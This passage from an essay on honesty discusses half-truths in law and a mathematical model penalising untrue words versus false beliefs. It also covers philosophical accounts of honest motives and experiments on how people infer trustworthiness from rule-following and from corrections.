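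Securities law also covers half-truths. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against fraud in selling shares, forbids a company to leave out an important fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. For example, a company that announces a record number of new customers may have to add that its biggest customer has left.

The difference makes sense because a lawyer in court can do more about a misleading answer than a car buyer can. The lawyer expects evasion, has a witness who must answer, and can study the transcript overnight. The buyer has none of these advantages and may not learn that he asked the wrong question until he has paid. The penalties also differ. If misleading answers counted as perjury, a nervous witness could go to prison for what a hostile lawyer later claimed he had implied. In a fraud case, the buyer usually has to show that he lost money and that he reasonably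 relied on what the seller said, which excludes many trivial complaints.

Courts are strictest with people whose clients aren't expected to test what they say. A trustee or lawyer has a fiduciary duty to act in the client's interests. If he fails to disclose a relevant fact, the law treats his silence as a misrepresentation, though an ordinary seller could often keep quiet and profit from the buyer's ignorance. *Thompson* fits this pattern fairly well. The person who took Thompson's call could not cross-examine him, but the company had already worked out what it thought he owed.

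Judging people by the impressions they create has a drawback, which Alexander and Sherwin illustrate with a job interview. The candidate wears a much better suit than he ever wears to work, stays cheerful despite a headache, and expresses an interest in Lincoln, Nebraska, that he does not feel. Read literally, the Model Penal Code makes several of these acts criminal, since he is creating false impressions to get a salary. No prosecutor would bring the case, but the candidate is relying on a shared sense of which impressions matter, and someone from a different background may not have it. A rule against false statements is easier to know in advance, and it would let him wear the suit but not invent a degree.

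### Putting a price on lies and on deception

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, use a mathematical model to work out what happens when untrue words and false beliefs carry separate penalties. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver wants to know. She might be a manager reporting to an investor on what her company is worth. She chooses her report to make this quantity as large as possible:

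P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

Here θ is the true value, s is what the sender has privately learned about it, and r is the number she reports. P(r), the receiver's estimate after he hears the report, comes first because the sender benefits from a high estimate whether or not it is accurate.

The second term is the penalty for untrue words. In the model, language is imperfect, so a report that follows the rules of language exactly would be s + x, where x is an accidental gap between the words and the facts. Bertomeu and Cheynel give the example of a job applicant whose grades and degrees don't quite match his ability. If his grades overstate his ability, x is positive. The sender's penalty grows as the report moves further from s + x, at a rate set by c. They call any such departure a lie, even if it misleads nobody.

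The third term is the penalty for false beliefs. E[θ|s] is the sender's best estimate of the true value, so she is penalized when the receiver believes something different, and e sets the rate. Both gaps are squared, so doubling a gap quadruples its penalty.

The receiver knows the penalties and can work out how the sender will respond to them. He therefore allows for her usual exaggeration and gives each report a certain weight, β, which is the amount his estimate rises when the report rises by one. In the simplest example, the sender knows the true value exactly, θ and x each have a variance of 1, and x averages zero. The weight is then the positive solution of

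eβ² + (2c − e)β − c = 0

The sender's average exaggeration is β/c. If c is 1 and e is 4, the equation becomes 4β² − 2β − 1 = 0, so β and the average exaggeration are both about 0.81. The table gives this case and three others. The receiver's uncertainty is 1 before he hears anything.

| Penalty for untrue words (c) | Penalty for false beliefs (e) | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty left | Share of x that gets into the report | Sender's average penalty |
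|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 28% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 72% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.76 | less than 0.01 | 3% | 4.81 |

In the first row, the sender is penalized only for untrue words. She reports what the language prescribes and adds 0.5. The receiver subtracts the 0.5, but he can't tell how much of the rest is fact and how much is the accidental gap, so half of his uncertainty remains. Raising c to 4 would cut the exaggeration to about 0.13 but leave him exactly as uncertain, because he was already allowing for the exaggeration.

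In the second row, the sender also loses when the receiver gets things wrong. She leaves most of x out of her report, even though this takes her further from the prescribed words. The applicant with flattering grades would play them down. The receiver learns nearly everything. She exaggerates more, because he gives more weight to a more informative report, so each extra point moves his estimate further. But he expects this too and subtracts it.

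The second and third rows show that, in the model, a heavier penalty for untrue words can leave the receiver worse informed. When c rises from 1 to 4, the sender moves back towards the prescribed words. She exaggerates less but lets more of x into the report, and the receiver's uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

In the last row, where the penalty for untrue words is smallest, the receiver learns almost everything. But the sender exaggerates by nearly ten and suffers heavily for it, and Bertomeu and Cheynel think a real sender in her position would probably refuse to communicate. If the penalty falls to zero, this kind of communication breaks down, because nothing ties her numbers to the facts and the receiver ignores them. She could still sort cases into broad groups, such as "good" and "bad", but could never convey everything she knew. Even people who mostly care about being understood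 therefore need some commitment to the literal meanings of words.

Bertomeu and Cheynel then look for the cheapest way to tell the receiver nearly everything. Their answer is a very high e with a moderate c. When e is very high, the sender makes sure that the receiver's belief is almost exactly right, so she pays almost nothing for false beliefs. Her remaining costs come from untrue words, and in the simple example they approach

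1/(2c) + c/2

The first part is the penalty for exaggerating. She exaggerates by about 1/c, so this penalty is (c/2)(1/c)², or 1/(2c). The second part is the penalty for leaving x out of the report. Leaving it out takes her away from the prescribed words by an amount whose average square is 1, so this penalty is c/2. A very small c leads to enormous exaggeration, while a large c penalizes her heavily for correcting the faults of the language. The total is lowest, at 1, when c is 1, and is more than twice as high when c is 4 or 1/4. The best c is lower when the language is less accurate, since punishing people for departing from a bad vocabulary does less good.

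The sender can do better still if the penalties for untruth and for misleading are linked. Bertomeu and Cheynel link them by making the penalty for an untrue statement larger when it also misleads and smaller when it doesn't. With the right combination of penalties, the receiver learns nearly everything and the sender's average penalty falls almost to zero. People do roughly the same when they excuse a letter-writer for signing himself "your obedient servant", which is untrue but misleads no one.

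These results depend heavily on the receiver knowing both penalties, working out the sender's strategy and subtracting exactly the right amount, whereas the shepherd had to guess at the haulier's discount. An investor who takes the report at face value will overestimate the company by an average of 0.81 in the second row, but only 0.15 in the third. He is better off with the stricter penalty for untrue words, although it leaves the sophisticated investor less well informed. Children, newcomers and people in a hurry also often take words at face value, and a strict rule protects them best.

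The penalty for untrue words is also easier to impose than the penalty for false beliefs. To penalize untrue words, an authority compares the report with what the rules of the language prescribe. To penalize false beliefs, it has to find out what the receiver came to believe and what the sender privately thought, which Bertomeu and Cheynel acknowledge is more complicated. They suggest that e can also stand for things that no court imposes, such as a guilty conscience or a stake in the receiver's success. For example, a manager who owns shares alongside her investors loses money when they make bad decisions.

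A person choosing a rule for herself knows what she believes, so she could in principle penalize herself for every false belief she causes. But she would also set the size of the penalty, and Bok's warning that people judge themselves too generously applies to that decision as much as to any lie.

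## What a record of literal truth shows about commitment

Hearers know only what a speaker has said and done, not what penalties she sets herself, and people with very different motives can build up the same long record of true statements. Kant's classic example, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a shopkeeper who keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. His customers are treated honestly, but Kant thought this was not enough to show that he acts from principles of honesty, because a shopkeeper with plenty of trade would lose by cheating.

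Kant went on to doubt whether anyone can be certain of acting purely from duty, since self-interest may always influence us without our noticing. The customers don't need that certainty. They mostly want to know what the shopkeeper will do when honesty stops paying, for instance in the week before he sells the shop and leaves town. His motives matter to them because a man who cares only about his reputation may start cheating that week.

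### Motives behind the same true statement

In *Honesty*, Um describes two people like the shopkeeper and finds neither praiseworthy. One is a merchant who avoids deceiving her customers only because she thinks honesty will maximise her profits. The other is a boy who keeps telling the truth because his mother's strict training has left him obsessed with not lying.

A customer who asked the merchant or the boy what a parcel weighed would get the same answer as from someone who wanted him to know. But the merchant would lie if lying paid better. The boy would not, but his obsession is with false statements, so it gives him no reason to avoid misleading people with true ones. He might also be what Um calls "too honest". Um's example is a person who gives a terrorist the cockpit password when he could easily save the passengers by deceiving the terrorist.

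Christian Miller requires an honest person to have good motives, and he accepts several. In an example Um borrows from Miller's book, somebody has admitted that his earlier businesses failed and has to explain why he didn't just lie. Miller would accept the answer that the other person deserved the truth, or that people need to be able to trust each other. He would also accept "I don't lie to my friends", "a good person wouldn't do that" and "it would not have been honest". He would not accept the merchant's answer, that honesty is profitable. Miller adds that the motive must be strong enough to hold up in different situations and must extend to all human beings, so a single true answer can't establish that a speaker has it.

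Um finds this list too broad, because it doesn't separate honesty from kindness or fairness. He also rejects two of the more specific answers. He argues that saying a lie would not have been honest doesn't explain why honesty matters, and that a person who mainly wants to be good is thinking about herself when she should be thinking about the hearer. Um's own answer is respect for the hearer's right not to be deceived. He allows that someone who reliably acts honestly for other reasons is honest to some degree, at least in her behaviour.

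The objection matters in practice to anyone judging a record. A friend who tells the truth out of kindness will probably lie out of kindness too, so we can't decide whether to believe him just from knowing that his motives are good. But Um's remedy seems too narrow. People's need to be able to trust each other is a reason as specific to honesty as the one Um gives, and on Mill's or Williams's account it is the better reason.

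Wanting to think well of oneself can also keep people fairly honest. In the interview *Are we in an honesty crisis?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), Miller describes an experiment that paid students 50 cents for each of 20 problems they solved. Students averaged 7 correct answers when the researchers marked the test and reported an average of 14 when they marked their own, though hardly anyone claimed all 20. When students signed an honour code first, the average fell back to 7. Miller concludes that most people want to cheat when nobody will catch them, but also want to keep seeing themselves as honest. This evidence calls for some caution because he mentions that a similar experiment, in which people first recalled the Ten Commandments, did not replicate.

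Paltering suits a person who is protecting this self-image, since he can still tell himself that he never lies.

### Caring about the rule and not its point

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. He contrasted them with someone whose only basic moral concern is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. This person helps a friend only because helping is right. Smith called such a concern a fetish and compared it to Bernard Williams's example of a man who rescues his drowning wife after reflecting that morality permits him to save her before a stranger. Williams thought this man had "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough.

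Whether the charge applies to someone who avoids false sentences but doesn't mind deceiving people depends on why he avoids them. Suppose Peter wants to do right and his parents taught him that honesty means not saying false things. He fits Smith's description, because he avoids false sentences only for the sake of doing right. The boy obsessed with not lying doesn't fit it. He may have no general interest in doing right and just can't bear to say something false. He has a fetish in a more ordinary sense, because he has become attached to the words and lost sight of what they were supposed to do for the hearer.

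Peter is the better person to deal with, although Smith criticizes people like him. If a customer convinces Peter that misleading people is also wrong, he will stop doing it, but the same argument would not persuade the boy.

This is one reason to think Smith was too critical of the desire to do right. Hallvard Lillehammer replied to him in 1997 that such a desire can be admirable when more personal concerns fail. A woman who has come to despise her business partner might notice a mistake in a contract that would cost him his savings. She no longer cares whether he understands his own affairs, but she points out the mistake because she thinks she ought to. It would be odd to call her desire to do right a fetish.

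Someone who thinks only about the rule when she speaks can also be defended. She may have adopted a strict rule because she knows how easily she would talk herself into exceptions. In conversation she asks only whether her sentence is true, but she chose the rule for her hearers' sake.

This defends her refusal to lie, but it would not excuse indifference to deception. The rule against false statements never forbids a speaker to correct a misunderstanding. If she adopted it for her listeners' sake, she has the same reason to correct their false conclusions, unless she must protect a confidence or someone's safety. A speaker who regularly leaves mistakes uncorrected when they benefit her can't use the strictness of her rule as an excuse.

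### Confucius and Mencius on keeping one's word

Early Confucian writers also distinguished rigid reliability from good character. In *Analects* 13.20, Zigong asks Confucius what makes someone worthy to be called a *shi*, an educated man fit for public office. Confucius gives the highest rank to a man who has a sense of shame and does not disgrace his ruler when sent abroad. He gives the second to a man whose relatives and neighbours praise how he treats his elders, and the third to a man who insists on keeping his word and finishing whatever he starts. He calls this third man stubborn and petty, but allows that he might still qualify.

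Mencius, who lived more than a century later, said in 4B11 that a great man does not insist on keeping his word or on carrying his actions through, and is guided only by what is right. The word both men use, *xin*, means keeping one's word, so they had promises in mind at least as much as statements of fact.

The Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* mentions a man called Weisheng who had arranged to meet a woman under a bridge. She did not come, and when the river rose he refused to leave and drowned clinging to a pillar. He kept his word to the letter, but the woman probably would not have wanted this. If the purpose of the appointment was for him to be there when she arrived, he would have done better to wait on the bank.

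Mencius's great man would have climbed out. But a rogue doesn't insist on keeping his word either, so a woman who finds nobody under the bridge can't tell which kind of man made the promise. Mencius's advice to the man doesn't help her decide whether to believe his next promise. She could more easily rely on Confucius's stubborn man, because he insists on keeping his word, and that may be why Confucius ranks him above the officials.

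### What a correction reveals

A simple calculation shows which parts of a speaker's record are evidence of her motives. Suppose Anna cares only about not saying anything false, while Bella cares about not deceiving people. A buyer in a furniture shop doesn't know which of them is serving her and thinks each is equally likely. If she asks when the shop closes, either would tell her the truth. Their answers to ordinary questions like this are equally likely to be true, so even after a thousand of them, she should still put the probability at 50 per cent for each.

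Then the buyer admires a pine table with an oak veneer and says how much she loves solid oak. The seller has said nothing false and could take the buyer's money without correcting her. Suppose Bella would correct the mistake 90 per cent of the time and Anna 20 per cent, perhaps when she feels generous. In a hundred such sales each, Bella would make 90 corrections and Anna 20. So if the seller corrects the buyer, the chance that the seller is Bella is 90 out of 110, or 82 per cent.

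Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities gives the same result. Even odds times 0.9/0.2 gives 4.5 to 1. If the occasions are independent, the buyer can multiply again for each new one she sees.

| What the buyer has seen | Chance that the seller is Bella |
|---|---|
| A thousand ordinary truths | 50% |
| One correction | 82% |
| Two corrections | 95% |
| One mistake left uncorrected | 11% |
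| One correction and one mistake left uncorrected | 36% |

A single silence is stronger evidence than a single correction, because Bella so rarely keeps quiet. But to use that evidence, the buyer would have to know that the seller had noticed her mistake. She may also never find out what the table is made of, and then she won't know about the most informative event in the seller's record.

These percentages assume that the seller loses something by correcting the buyer. If buyers always discover the veneer and demand refunds, Anna might correct 80 per cent of such mistakes to save herself trouble, and one correction would then raise the chance that the seller is Bella only to 53 per cent. Kant's shopkeeper would correct them too. A cunning seller might even point out a small scratch so that the buyer will trust her about the wood.

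A record of literal truth still helps to rule out habitual liars. Someone who lied at random in one statement out of ten would have only a 4 per cent chance of making thirty statements without a lie. But most people probably pass this test. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miller describes a 2010 survey of about a thousand people in which 60 per cent said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours. About 5 per cent of the participants told half of all the lies. The survey relied on people telling the truth about their lies, but if it is roughly right, a day without lies shows only that a speaker probably doesn't belong to the small minority who lie often.

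### When a justified lie looks like any other

A speaker who cares about the purposes of honesty may also say something false to serve them, and this damages her record of literal truth. The shepherd with 80 sheep told the haulier he had 100, expecting him to subtract a fifth. A customer who just wanted a bigger lorry would also have said 100. When the haulier counts the sheep, either of them can say he raised the number only because he expected the haulier to lower it.

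Suppose that in a given year, 1 in 100 people who care about not deceiving others tell a lie of this kind, and 10 in 100 opportunists tell one and offer the same excuse. If the haulier initially thought the shepherd was equally likely to be either kind of person, then after the lie and the excuse there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the shepherd cares about not deceiving others.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, use a mathematical model to explain why observers might refuse to accept excuses. They start with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who have agreed to clean whenever each judges that it is their turn. When Alice says she has been too busy, Bob can't tell whether this is true or she is being lazy. With a fixed rota, missing her turn breaks the agreement whatever the reason. The rota sometimes makes Alice clean when she is ill,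 but she can't exploit it by making excuses.

In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common task. Some of them face real hardship, which makes contributing cost more than it is worth to everyone. Observers see who contributed, but they sometimes mistake an idler for someone in hardship. They then decide whom to trust. Trusting someone costs *c*, and the observer gets *b* back if that person repays the trust. A flexible norm, under which observers forgive anyone who seems to have had an excuse, can survive only if

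pR / (p + (1 − p)εF) ≥ c/b

Here *p* is the share of people who face hardship, *R* is the share who would repay trust, *F* is the share who shirk when they have no excuse, and *ε* is the chance that a shirker passes as a hardship case. The left side is the proportion of apparently excused people who deserve trust.

Suppose that 20 of 100 people face hardship and that 70 per cent of people repay trust, so 14 of the 20 deserve it. Suppose also that reliable people return twice what they are entrusted with, so trusting a group is worthwhile if at least half its members are reliable. If 20 of the other 80 people shirk and a quarter of them fake an excuse successfully, observers see 25 people with apparently good excuses, of whom 14, or 56 per cent, deserve trust. If faking becomes easier, so that 24 people shirk and half of them succeed, only 14 of 32, or 44 per cent, deserve trust. Observers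 then do better to trust only those who contributed, though this is unfair to the 14 who deserve trust.

Lying fits this pattern if we treat a situation that calls for a false statement as the hardship. The model then suggests that people will forgive lies when they can check the excuse or know the liar well. Neighbours can check afterwards that a fugitive was hiding upstairs and that the man at the door had a sword, but a haulier can't check what a shepherd was thinking. Lie-Panis and colleagues have shown that a rigid standard can make sense for observers, but they collected no new data, so they haven't shown that this is why people hold one.

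The people in this model also differ only in their patience. None of them cares about anyone else, and those who repay trust do so because they value their future reputation. Observers can therefore learn from someone's strictness that he is reliable without learning that his motives are good. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business, would do very well in this model until he was about to leave town and no longer needed his reputation there.

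### How people judge rule-followers

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people trust someone more for sticking to a moral rule. Their experiments were about killing, not lying. In the main case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned that another person had either approved of the push, because it is better to save five lives than one, or rejected it, because killing is just wrong even if it has good consequences. They then decided how much of a small sum to entrust to that person, who could return some of it or keep it all.

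In a version with real money and 144 participants, people entrusted 59 per cent of the sum to the person who kept to the rule and 40 per cent to the one who would break it. Everett and colleagues then varied the case.

| Case | Entrusted to the person who rejected the killing | Entrusted to the person who approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger off the bridge | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
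| Diverting the trolley towards one worker on another track | 53% | 59% |
| Killing a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the third row could be due to chance. In a larger experiment with 740 people, participants again trusted the rule-follower with more money in the footbridge case but not when the trolley could be diverted. Participants who would themselves have pushed the stranger generally entrusted similar amounts to both kinds of person, so the preference for rule-followers did not come simply from liking people who agreed with them.

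Everett and colleagues attribute the pattern to respect for persons. Pushing the stranger uses him as a tool for saving the others, whereas killing the soldier carries out his own wish. Pizarro, quoted by Newswise, thought people like such rule-followers because their rules stress respect for what others want, not because they are "sticklers for the letter of the law". The soldier case doesn't test this cleanly, because the person who approved of the killing said it would reduce suffering and didn't mention the soldier's wishes. Participants also rated the person who refused as more moral than the one who approved, although they entrusted him with less money.

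In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman asked Crockett whether people like rule-following itself or like trustworthy people. Crockett answered that people can't look inside someone's head, so they infer trustworthiness from his judgements. This explanation fits the results better than a taste for rules, since participants stopped favouring the rule-follower when his rule no longer seemed to protect anyone.

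FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication of the main finding by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, but *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) disputes how general the preference is. None of these experiments tested whether the pattern carries over to honesty. If it does, people should trust a strict truth-teller while her strictness seems to express respect for them, and trust her less once they see her using true words to deceive them.

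People may also judge a speaker by whether she stops to calculate. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people put more trust in those who helped others without weighing the cost than in those who weighed it first. The uncalculating helpers were also more trustworthy. Similarly, a customer might feel safer with a seller who never thinks of lying than with one who considers it and decides against it. But participants calculated less when they knew others could see how they decided, so an uncalculating manner can be partly a performance.

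This result is now in some doubt. In 2024, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers, including this one. For this paper they used 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* records the attempt as a failure. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the paper, though one failed replication does not refute everything in it.

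Bluntness is another poor guide to motives. Emma Levine and David Munguia Gomez (2021), in *"I'm Just Being Honest"*, ran five experiments in which people gave advice or played games for money. People were more willing to act selfishly when the selfish choice was also the honest one. They were also honest more often when it benefited them than when it benefited someone else. Levine and Munguia Gomez thought most of this reflected a real preference for honesty, not just a search for excuses. Yet even people with nothing to gain could hurt someone by telling the truth, because they avoided finding out how it would affect that person.

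A colleague who tells everyone that their work is bad may sincerely value honesty and still care little whether they learn anything from him. Whether he mentions his own mistakes would be more revealing.

### Conduct that separates the motives

A speaker who wants people to understand her does more than the rule against false statements requires. After accurately explaining a treatment, a doctor may ask her patient to explain it back to her, and correct him if he has the dose wrong. A doctor who cared only about the truth of her own statements would have stopped after her explanation.

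Volunteering a correction is better evidence of a commitment to honesty when the speaker loses something by it. If the seller tells the buyer about the veneer and loses £400, she is less likely to be acting from self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper, especially if the buyer is a tourist who will never come back or write a review. An obsession with not lying doesn't explain it either, since she could have avoided lying by saying nothing. She may still have acted from kindness rather than honesty. To find out, one would have to see her tell someone an unwelcome truth when a lie would have pleased him more and done her no harm.

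A speaker who has told a justified lie can distinguish herself from an opportunist by disclosing it. The haulier thought there was a 9 per cent chance that the shepherd meant well, or odds of 1 to 10. Suppose that 80 per cent of well-meaning liars would own up unprompted when the lorry arrived, but only 10 per cent of opportunists would. If the shepherd owns up, the odds rise eightfold to 8 to 10, or 44 per cent. This repairs most of the damage but not all, so the shepherd still has a reason to avoid such lies when something else would work.

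If the shepherd explains himself only after the haulier has counted the sheep and complained, the explanation is worth very little, because an opportunist would give one too. It is worth more if he invites the haulier to count the sheep and promises to give the exact number next time, because that makes it harder for him to inflate the number again.

Saying the choice was difficult probably helps less. In one of the footbridge experiments, some participants learned that the person who approved of pushing the stranger had found the decision very hard. They thought better of his morals than participants who heard he had found it easy, but there was no clear sign that they entrusted him with more money.

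Disclosure is not always possible or wise. Nobody owes the murderer an explanation while he is still looking for his victim, and telling Garth that his carers lied about his husband would only hurt him again. But the carers can write down what they told him and show the note to his daughter, who can then object if she thinks they lied for their own convenience.
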